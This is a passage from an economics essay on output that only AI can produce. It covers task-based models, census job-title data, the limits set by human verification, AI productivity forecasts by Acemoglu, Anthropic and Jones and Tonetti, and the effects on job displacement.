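The argument is a good reason to expect new output to matter more than cheaper versions of old output. But the diagram has no area for tasks that machines do alone, even though Brynjolfsson mentions that machines can perceive and understand things that people cannot. This omission affects his main claim, that people stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power when AI lets them do things they never could before. That is true of a doctor who decides what to do about an early cancer that AI has found, but not of anyone when a marketplace translates millions of listings overnight. The translations are just as new, but they do not give any translator a stronger claim to a share of their value.

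Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, treat AI as a tool that workers use. In one of their two models, AI changes which tasks workers can do with their existing skills. An example is a shopkeeper who never learned to program but builds a website with AI. In this model, the tasks that few workers can do become bottlenecks, so productivity depends heavily on them. However, the two models leave out capital, so they cannot represent income moving from workers to the owners of machines. They also cannot represent a task that no worker takes part in.

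*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) does include capital. In its model, AI can speed up a task for people, take it over, or simplify it by reducing the skill it requires. Simplification opens existing jobs to workers who could not do them before. Like the shopkeeper's website, this work is new to the worker but not to the economy, because each occupation keeps the same list of tasks.

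Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, come closer to representing work beyond human limits. They describe a worker by every combination of tasks the worker could finish in a day. AI can add combinations that the worker could never manage alone, but it also takes some of the worker's time, because the worker has to instruct it and review the results.

The model sensibly includes supervision, which limits output. If a person spent one second reviewing each translation of eBay's 2.4 billion listings, the job would take about 667,000 hours, and finishing it in an eight-hour night would take more than 83,000 people. The model fits an engineer who checks what an agent has written. It would fit bulk output that nobody reads before it is used only if supervision time per item could fall almost to zero.

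### Machines as a substitute workforce

Models of much more advanced AI often go to the other extreme and leave people out, but they still define machines by the human workers they replace. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, has "digital workers" that can do tasks traditionally done by humans, and assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* likewise defines AI as an increase in the tasks that capital can do in place of labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also lets AI raise productivity in tasks that still need people. These models can represent an economy that produces far more than people could, since digital workers can outnumber human ones, but they have no category for tasks that only machines can do.

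*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Growth requires bottleneck work but can continue without supplementary work. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Even so, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The equation behind this is similar to Jones and Tonetti's. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model, Restrepo writes each kind of work as the amount people do plus the amount computers do. People with a given skill can do only certain kinds of work, so one could represent a machine-only task as one that no skill group can do, without changing the equation.

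Restrepo's result is an extreme case of the labour share falling without matching displacement. Suppose people earn $60 billion doing the same work every year, while income from everything else grows from $40 billion to $5,940 billion. The labour share drops from 60% to 1%, although nobody has lost a task or taken a pay cut. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power may go to more important problems, such as reducing existential risks.

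His model also puts a limit on wages. In the long run, people earn what it would cost to have computers do their work. Like human hours, this limit cannot be used to value a machine-only task, because people cannot do that task.

Among recent work, Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) comes closest to a theory of machines that create new goods. Trammell argues that economic theory alone cannot determine how much faster GDP would grow if machines did everything and new goods kept appearing. One reason is that GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose output of the old goods grows by 50% a year and output of the new ones by 2%. If people divide their spending equally between the two, GDP grows by 26%. If they like the new goods enough to spend 95% of their money on them, GDP grows by only 4.4%. Models like this can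 include output that no human workforce could have produced, but their GDP figures may be a poor measure of its value.

### One step that only a machine can do

A product can also need both a machine-only task and a lot of human work. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, all required for each unit of output. People can do any step by hand or with AI's help, or the firm can assign consecutive steps to AI as an unbroken "chain".

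When a job is a chain of steps, a firm may use AI even for steps that people do better. Suppose a report takes three steps. AI is much cheaper at the first and last, and a person is $1 cheaper at the middle one. If passing the file to a person and back costs $3, the firm will use AI for all three. A list of the tasks that AI does better than people would leave out the middle step, even though AI does it.

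People can do every step by hand in this model, so they could have produced all of its output. If they could not do one of the steps, the whole product would be AI-only, even if people did all the rest, because each unit needs every step. For example, treating a pancreatic cancer a year before any specialist could have seen it depends on a model's reading of the scan, but doctors still have to confirm the diagnosis and treat the patient.

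Acemoglu and colleagues give radiology as an example of an occupation that grew out of advances in radiography. Taking an X-ray was a machine-only task from the beginning, because no person could see through a patient's skin, and it created work for the people who read the images.

Machine-only tasks and reinstatement can therefore come from the same invention. In the economy with 60 human tasks out of 100, suppose 20 new machine-only tasks create 30 new tasks for people. People then do 90 of 150 tasks, and the labour share is still 60%. If the machine-only tasks create fewer than 30 new tasks for people, the labour share falls, although people have more tasks than before.

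## New jobs and tasks for people

The effect of machine-only tasks on wages and the labour share depends partly on how many new tasks for people come with them. The longest record of new human tasks comes from the job titles that Americans write on census forms. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, used these titles to trace new work from 1940 to 2018.

### Counting new job titles

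The Census Bureau keeps an index of roughly 35,000 occupational titles, which its coders use to classify people's answers about their jobs. When a title that fits no existing entry keeps turning up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Fingernail technician entered the index in 2000, sommelier in 2010 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and discarded new entries that only reworded old ones.

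By one estimate, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The census does not publish how many people hold each title, so the estimate is based on the assumption that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, this method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work.

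The 60% is probably too high. A follow-up study by the same economists, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), uses job descriptions that individual workers wrote between 2011 and 2023. It found that 18.3% of workers held titles introduced since 1970, whereas the earlier method gives about a third. The earlier method gives a higher figure because it assumes that new titles attract workers immediately, when in fact this takes time. The error may be smaller for the 60%, because many of those titles have had decades longer to attract workers.

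### Inventions that create work and inventions that remove it

To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if its text resembled the occupation's job titles, which describe what the occupation produces, and as automating the occupation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform. A patent could count as both or neither. For example, a method for strengthening fingernails augments the work of beauticians, while an automatic mail-processing machine automates the work of mail handlers.

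Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new titles over a decade. Automation patents had no reliable effect on new titles once the economists accounted for augmentation. To estimate causal effects, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, which predict later inventions but whose timing was hard to anticipate. They estimated that 10% more augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more automation lowered it by 0.42%.

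The balance seems to have shifted against workers:

| Effect on an occupation's employment growth over a decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmentation patents | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| 10% more automation patents | −0.28% | −0.51% |
| 10% more of both | +0.24% | −0.23% |

The figures for the earlier period are imprecise, especially those for automation, and Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too new to settle the question. The estimates also compare occupations with each other, so they don't measure how technology changed total employment.

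New titles also depend on demand. They appeared faster in occupations that gained customers as the population's age structure changed, and more slowly in those that faced competition from Chinese imports. AI-only output could therefore lead to new titles indirectly. If overnight translation brings a marketplace many more foreign orders, some of its staff may specialise in a kind of customs work that nobody does full time now.

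### Higher pay that fades

New work tends to go to younger and better-educated people, and it pays slightly more. In the 2011–2023 data, workers with new titles earned 1.8% more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was larger for recent titles, and larger still for recent titles linked to technology:

| When the title appeared | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
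|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |

Autor and colleagues suggest that new work pays more because few people have the skills at first, and that the premium fades as others learn them. The pattern appears in both technology-linked and other work, which makes it less likely that the newest titles just happen to be better jobs. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) describes a second paper, developed independently with different data, that also finds a fading premium.

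If AI creates jobs that require scarce skills, such as judging whether an unusual scan is a false alarm, those jobs may pay well for a while. The extra pay could disappear sooner than it did for new kinds of work in the past if AI learns the skills before many people do.

### Output that gives nobody a new title

A count of job titles cannot measure AI-only output, because production without workers creates no job title. eTranslation translated 890 million pages, 700,000 people's worth of documents, but no job title on a census form reflects that volume. The people who build and run the service would have the same titles if it translated a tenth as much. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the census index since 2000, and the title applies whether a person's system makes one product or thousands.

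Suppose a company's ten AI specialists run a service that writes 50 kinds of report, and a year later it writes 5,000 kinds. The range of products has grown a hundredfold, but the numbers of job titles and workers haven't changed. A new job title can also appear without a new product. People worked as sommeliers long before the title was added to the list in 2010, so the new entry shows that the job had become common enough to list, not that anyone had invented a new service.

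Autor and colleagues consider it plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but write that "we are not able to measure such tasks". Their patent data don't identify these tasks either, because the researchers classify each patent by its resemblance to human jobs. A patent for a machine-only task might resemble no human job and end up in the "neither" group, along with any other patent whose wording is unlike a job description.

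The index also ends in 2018, before chatbots, and its 1990 and 2010 editions added few titles, probably because the Census Bureau had other priorities. Autor and colleagues propose looking for new specialties directly in what workers write on census forms, which would reveal new human work sooner than waiting for the bureau to add titles. This method would still miss work done only by machines, because only people fill in the forms.

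### When AI output needs people

AI-only output creates human work when somebody has to choose among the results, check them, test them or act on them. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for instance, proposed about 380,000 crystals that it predicted to be the most stable. A chemist who spent five minutes on each one would need about 16 working years to choose which to make. Making and testing even a few hundred would then require laboratory staff.

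Acting on a result can take far more work than checking it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients for possible pancreatic cancer, and doctors spend three hours checking each one, or 3,000 hours in total. If 200 patients have cancer and each needs 100 hours of care, treatment takes another 20,000 hours. Not all of that is extra work, because some of those patients would have needed treatment later anyway.

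Little of this would show up as new job titles, because radiologists, surgeons and nurses would be doing more of what they already do. To measure how much human work AI-only output creates, economists would have to count hours as well as job titles.

Most cheap AI-only output isn't worth enough to pay for much human work. In the earlier example of literature reviews, the additional reviews were worth about $14 each on average to buyers who paid $2. The remaining $12 would pay for 12 minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time. When output is AI-only because people would cost too much to produce it, it often isn't worth the cost of having people check it carefully either. Human work is more likely to follow when the output is very valuable, as with an early cancer diagnosis, and people couldn't produce it because it was beyond their ability or needed too many of them at once.

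### Human checking as a limit

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human verification will limit how much machine work is usable. Output gets cheaper to produce as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens as AI takes on longer and riskier tasks.

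Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 reports a month, and each takes half an hour to check. Five reviewers who each work 150 hours a month can check 1,500. If the system starts writing 100,000 reports a month, the five reviewers can still check only 1,500. A sixth reviewer could check another 300. If checking makes each report worth $40 more, the sixth reviewer's work would add $12,000 a month, which would justify paying that reviewer $9,000.

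In this example, human checking complements AI output, so more reports can make reviewers more valuable. But the company might sell the reports unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do this, because the firm keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. Recorded output would then rise even if much of it was wrong or useless. Their limit therefore applies to how much output people can trust, not how much companies produce or sell.

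They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and firms may give those junior tasks to AI. Experienced staff, meanwhile, turn their knowledge into training data each time they correct a model.

The argument is most persuasive where mistakes are costly and hard to notice. Elsewhere, checking every item is a waste. Suppose 5% of a marketplace's translated listings contain an error, and each error costs an average of 10 cents in lost sales. Perfect checking would save half a cent per listing, but one second of a translator's time costs about 0.8 cents at the American median wage. The marketplace should therefore leave most listings unchecked and look for problems in its sales figures or in a small sample.

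### Machines that check the work

Catalini and colleagues' limit is weakest where a machine can verify the result reliably. For example, nobody has to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof to know that each step follows. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits automatic proof checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and argues that other sciences will not speed up as much until they do something similar.

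Using one AI model to check another is less reliable than using a proof checker such as Lean. Catalini and colleagues warn that the checking model may miss the same errors that the first model makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of the errors lets 10 bad reports through. If it was trained on similar data to the model that wrote the reports and makes similar mistakes, it might miss half and let 50 through, while the company believes it has verified everything. Lean avoids this problem because it applies fixed logical rules instead of judging whether an argument looks right.

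Many questions have no such rules. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers on novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a model trained on human ratings did much better and came close to the consistency of peer reviewers. This suggests that AI can take over some of the work of choosing which ideas to pursue, though a model that agrees with experts can still be wrong. It also fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that experts' judgements will help train their replacements.

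The need for human verification limits some fields today, but probably won't limit all of them permanently. Checking a proof no longer takes much human time, while testing a drug still requires patients and takes years. An AI that correctly predicts a trial's result may not remove the need for the trial, because regulators and doctors want evidence from people who took the drug.

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

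For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to payroll records. About 8% of workers said that chatbots had created new tasks for them. These included some workers who did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check homework for chatbot use.

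The 8% is a share of workers, not of working hours. If each of those workers spent 5% of the week on the new tasks, the tasks would take up only 0.4% of all working time. The payroll records showed no significant change in hours or earnings, so any new work had mostly fitted into existing jobs.

The teachers' example also shows that new human work doesn't always come from valuable AI output. Teachers who police homework are dealing with a problem AI created, but a survey that counts this as a new task puts it in the same category as acting on an early diagnosis. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long jobs on their own, so workers today may have more output to check or may have handed some of the checking to AI.

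### More ideas than laboratories can test

Science is a good place to look for testing work, because AI can suggest ideas much faster than laboratories can try them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. A large minority said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research, but also that they spent substantial time verifying its output.

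A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is evidence that testing has become scarcer relative to ideas, but not that more people are doing tests. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test eight. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests nine. Its backlog now grows by 11 a month instead of two, although it does only one more test. If many of the extra hypotheses are not worth testing, the backlog also overstates the demand for laboratory staff.

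Laboratories that use AI to run simulations or rule out weak ideas before testing them could instead see their backlog shrink. AI helps less with physical experiments, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, quotes Codreanu as saying that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Google and Google DeepMind employ many of the survey's researchers, so these sources are not independent.

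Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers without sending another message, by reading them carefully or testing them in the laboratory.

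AlphaFold is a more direct test of whether AI-only output leads to more experiments. It gave laboratories far more to investigate than they could ever handle, yet Hill and Stein found that the total number of structures they determined hardly changed. The predictions may have made each experiment more useful, but they brought in no extra money for staff or equipment.

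## What this changes in productivity forecasts

Productivity forecasters have to decide how much output that only AI can produce will add to the economy. Most avoid the question by starting from work that people already do and estimating how much cheaper AI will make it.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He first published the forecast in 2024. It rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain is the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks:

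| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Exposed work that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of the economy |
| Labour cost saved on that work | 27% | |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | 14.4% of total cost saved |
| TFP gain | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

The 27% is the average of two experiments, one in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and one in which it made customer service staff 14% more productive. Acemoglu thought this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, he lowered his limit to 0.53%.

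The estimate that firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed work looks too low today. It comes from a study of computer vision. Firms often have to pay for custom vision systems, but most can use a chatbot with little setup. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed work, the productivity gain would be 2.9%.

None of these changes would make the forecast count AI-only output, because the 19.9% covers only work that people were already doing. Suppose buyers spend $10 billion a year on contract translation and nothing on overnight translation of marketplace catalogues, and AI cuts the cost of both by 90%. The formula counts $9 billion for the contracts and nothing for the catalogues. The forecast would be the same even if marketplaces then began spending $5 billion a year on catalogue translation.

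Acemoglu knows that AI can create new tasks, and his other work treats new tasks as a major source of growth. He left them out of his 0.66% estimate, along with AI's effects on science, because he thought large scientific effects were unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones. That objection to the paper's scope is fair, but AlphaFold's record gives some support to his view on timing, since Hill and Stein found no clear rise in early drug testing three years after its release.

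Acemoglu also warns that new tasks can be harmful. A company might use AI to design algorithms that manipulate people into spending more time or money online. In an illustrative calculation based on social media, he finds that such tasks could raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by 0.72%. This can happen when people use a product because everyone else does, even though they would prefer that nobody used it.

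### Bigger numbers from the same formula

Other forecasters have put different figures into Acemoglu's formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times his figure.

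Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations is higher still. The 1.8 points a year of extra labour productivity growth imply about 1.1 points of TFP growth, or roughly 11% over the decade:

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 11% |
| Saving on that work | 27% of labour cost | 80% of time |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% |

Anthropic's wider coverage makes its result about 2.4 times as large as Acemoglu's, and its larger saving multiplies that by about six. An 80% time saving is a fivefold speedup, which Anthropic enters as its natural logarithm, ln(5) or 1.61, where Acemoglu enters 0.27.

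The estimate could be too low by METR's inequalities, because Anthropic weights each task by the time people spent on it before AI and assigns no gain to tasks it did not observe. It could also be too high because, as METR notes, people bring Claude the requests it speeds up most. If the fivefold speedup applied to only a quarter of the time under each official heading, and the rest of the work took as long as before, the estimate would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.45.

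AI-only output, such as a response to a request that nobody would have paid a person to handle, can therefore raise the speedup Anthropic measures. But the weights include only work that people used to do, so the estimate measures neither replacement output alone nor both kinds of output together.

Anthropic has since lowered its 1.8-point forecast. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that Claude succeeded less often on jobs that would take people longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude's success rate in one set of data fell below 50% on jobs that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, where users can correct mistakes, Anthropic put that point at about 19 hours. Allowing for failures cut the forecast to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for bottlenecks cut it further.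 The conversations date from November 2025 and mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the correction for failures would probably be smaller with current models.

### When AI speeds up research

All these estimates treat AI as a cut in the cost of existing work. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which AI also helps to produce ideas. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Their preliminary draft from March 2026 has two main versions:

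| | Machines improve as in American private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a task | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend by 2060 | grows without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

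The dates in the right-hand column are not predictions. The simulation behind them begins around 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate.

The left-hand version is close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback from ideas to output and back to research in a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. They calculate that Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. At 0.95 growth would eventually reach 19% a year, and at 0.9 only 9%, so a small error in Φ greatly changes the long-run growth rate, although the economy approaches these rates very slowly.

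The inputs are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call heroic. Their January draft projected that incomes in 2060 would be 19% above trend instead of 13%.

The acceleration is slow because of weak links, the tasks that people still do and get better at only gradually. Suppose machines could suddenly do, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, all the tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)):

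| Tasks done without limit | Gain at σ = 0.25 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Unlimited software would be worth only about 2% of GDP at the middle elasticity, because people would still have to do everything else. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the published version of the argument, in which Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

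The formula allows for far larger changes than Hulten's theorem does, but it also assigns no gain to a product with no initial spending, because s is zero. In the simulations, new products could enter only through a general productivity factor, which also covers quality improvements and wasted resources. Jones and Tonetti start this factor at −0.6% a year to fit past data and let it fade to zero, so AI-only products add nothing to their forecast through it.

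Adding such products would not remove the weak links, because many new products also depend on old tasks. A model that finds pancreatic cancers nobody could see is worth much less if surgeons have no time to operate. Marketplace translation is less constrained, although someone still has to pack and ship the extra orders.

The main disagreement is whether AI will soon take over the weak links themselves. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, criticises a fast scenario from Jones in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

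The critics have a good point that research in Jones and Tonetti's model cannot become automated sooner than the rest of the economy, because researchers make ideas out of the same final good that households consume. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code, while kindergarten teaching has hardly changed. Growth could be faster in a model where research is automated first, but that model would also need to include laboratory work and clinical trials, which AI has sped up far less than coding.

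### How much AI-only products would have to matter

Feenstra's correction, which uses the share of spending that new products have after they arrive, can supply what these forecasts leave out. Working backwards, one can ask how much buyers would have to spend on AI-only products for the gain to match each forecast:

| Gain to match | Share of spending needed at an elasticity of 4 | At an elasticity of 2 |
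|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 0.66% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's original estimate, about 11% | 27% | 10% |

AI-only products could plausibly double the productivity gain Acemoglu forecasts, but to match Anthropic's forecast they would have to transform how households and businesses spend their money. The elasticity matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it for AI-only products. It is probably lower for a new way of detecting cancer, which has few close substitutes, than for a slightly better meeting briefing, which has many.

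In dollars, even the smaller shares are large. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts annual investment in data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion, or about 2.5% of GDP. That implies a GDP of about $34 trillion, so matching Acemoglu's estimate would take about $660 billion of spending a year at an elasticity of 4, or $220 billion at an elasticity of 2. At $2 each, $660 billion would buy 330 billion AI reports a year, nearly 1,000 for every American.

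The low value of much newly cheap work matters for productivity forecasts. Cadillac tasks can fill a working day and still make up less than 2% of the economy.

AI companies would have to earn only part of the $660 billion. In BEA's example of the software designer, $25 of the program's $100 price paid for AI. At that share, AI companies would need about $165 billion if the elasticity is 4, or $55 billion if it is 2.

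The required share would rise if AI drove some human services off the market or if some AI-only products were harmful. If the lost services used to account for 0.5% of spending, AI-only products would need about 2.4% of spending, up from 2.0%, to match Acemoglu's forecast at an elasticity of 4. Harmful products are a more serious problem because Feenstra's formula counts all spending as evidence of benefit. Applied to Acemoglu's 2% of GDP from manipulative tasks, the formula gives a gain of about 0.7%, whereas he calculates a loss of about the same size.

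But the formula misses free products and can understate very cheap ones. The July 2026 survey of chatbot users put their consumer surplus at $183 billion a year, about 0.5% of GDP. If that figure is right, American users' gain is already not far short of what Acemoglu expected from AI after ten years. Part of that gain comes from replacement output, though.

Both the surplus and Feenstra's gain measure welfare, and official TFP can miss much of a welfare gain because of how price indexes treat new products. If AI-only products were worth 0.66% of spending to households, and AI also saved 0.66% on existing work, people could be about 1.3% better off while official TFP rose by 0.66%.

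### What the 2026 figures show

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but economists disagree about how much of the increase is real and how much is due to AI. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. Jason Furman calculates that growth has averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

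Estimates of productivity growth in 2025 differ widely. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that growth had roughly doubled, to about 2.7%, as companies began to benefit from earlier AI spending. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished by The Nightly, estimated 1.9%, just below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* starts from a measured rate of about 2.5% but argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

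TFP has been weaker than output per hour, as one would expect during an investment boom, because workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if nobody uses the equipment any better. In the Yicai article, the economist Ilian Mihov says that TFP does not explain the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and that by his calculation TFP fell in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes Federal Reserve researchers' comparison with the 1990s, when output per hour also began to accelerate faster than TFP. Weak TFP in the first years of a boom is therefore poor evidence about its eventual size.

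The timing also gives reason to doubt that generative AI caused much of the pickup in productivity. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of American labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software. That supports a large role for digital technology, but the acceleration started five years before ChatGPT.

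In November, Furman judged that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large", though he believes a small increase has begun. He estimates that the data centre boom has raised GDP by only 0.3%, because firms import about three-quarters of the extra investment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings his estimate to 0.6%. These are effects of spending, so his simulation would give the same figures even if the AI's output were useless.

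In July, Furman expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and thought AI might already have added a total of about half a percentage point since 2019. He said perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, most barely use it, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. Using Anthropic's conversion from labour productivity to TFP, that half a point would be about 0.3% of TFP, nearly half of Acemoglu's ten-year limit.

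Acemoglu's forecast gain of less than 0.07 points a year is too small for official data to confirm or rule out, because estimates for 2025 differ by 0.8 points. The data are more useful for testing large forecasts. If AI were already adding Anthropic's original 1.8 points to the growth rate of the 2010s, output per hour would be rising by 3.3% a year, well above any of these estimates. Anthropic assumed that adoption would take ten years, so slower growth in 2026 does not refute its forecast, but companies would have to use AI much more productively for the forecast to come true.

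## What this changes in forecasts of job displacement

AI can't directly displace more hours of work in an activity than people spent on it, or would have spent without AI. Suppose people used to write 100 literature reviews a year at 40 hours each, or 4,000 hours in all, and AI now writes 100,000 a year. Writing that many by hand would take 2,000 full-time employees, but the AI displaces the work of at most two, because nobody was writing the other 99,900 reviews.

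The limit is higher if the activity was growing. If people would have written 150 reviews this year without AI, AI could displace 6,000 hours of work, including 2,000 for which no company had yet hired anyone. The limit applies to one activity at a time, so it does not cap how much AI-written reviews might affect jobs elsewhere.

AI revenue is also a poor guide to lost jobs. At $2 each, 100,000 AI reviews bring in $200,000, while the 100 human reviews cost $120,000 in wages at $30 an hour. If AI wrote only those 100, revenue would be only $200, but AI could still displace $120,000 of labour.

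Token use has the same problem, and it can rise while spending falls. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI. Companies were using more tokens, but the price of a million tokens had fallen from about $1.15 in March to $0.68, and monthly AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% among the heaviest spenders. None of these figures measures whether a company needed fewer people.

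### How AI-only output can still affect jobs

New products compete with old ones for people's money. Suppose a household moves $100 a month of spending from concerts to AI-made games that no human studio could have produced. If $60 of the concert spending went to wages but only $10 of the games spending does, demand for labour falls by $50 a month, even though AI has not taken over any of the concert workers' tasks. If the household had instead cut back on something for which less of the spending went to wages than for the games, demand for labour would have risen. A forecast based only on which tasks AI can do would miss both effects.

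Cheap output can also create work for people who use it or check it. When AI replaces existing work, each unit takes fewer workers to produce, but more units sell at the lower price. Suppose a report costs $100 to produce, including $60 of wages, and sells at cost. If AI halves the labour and costs $2 per report, the price falls to $72. Sales would then have to double to keep everyone employed, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.1.

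Demand has sometimes grown enough to offset the labour saved by machines. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), an economist's newsletter essay, cites James Bessen's finding that power looms cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet textile employment rose for decades because people bought so much more cloth. Employment fell only later, once demand growth slowed.

People never produced AI-only output, so no one loses a job producing it, and any human work it needs is extra. The amount of extra work depends on whether the output is valuable enough to justify paying for people's time, and much of it is not valuable enough.

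AI-only output can make people better off without giving them more money to spend on other things, so it creates fewer jobs through higher incomes than it might seem to. In the earlier example, people bought so many more literature reviews at $2 that their total spending stayed at $200,000, which left them no more money than before for restaurants or childcare. AI-only output does raise demand for other things when it raises somebody's income, as it does for a seller whose translated listings attract foreign buyers. The effect on jobs then depends on who gets the income and how much labour goes into what they buy.

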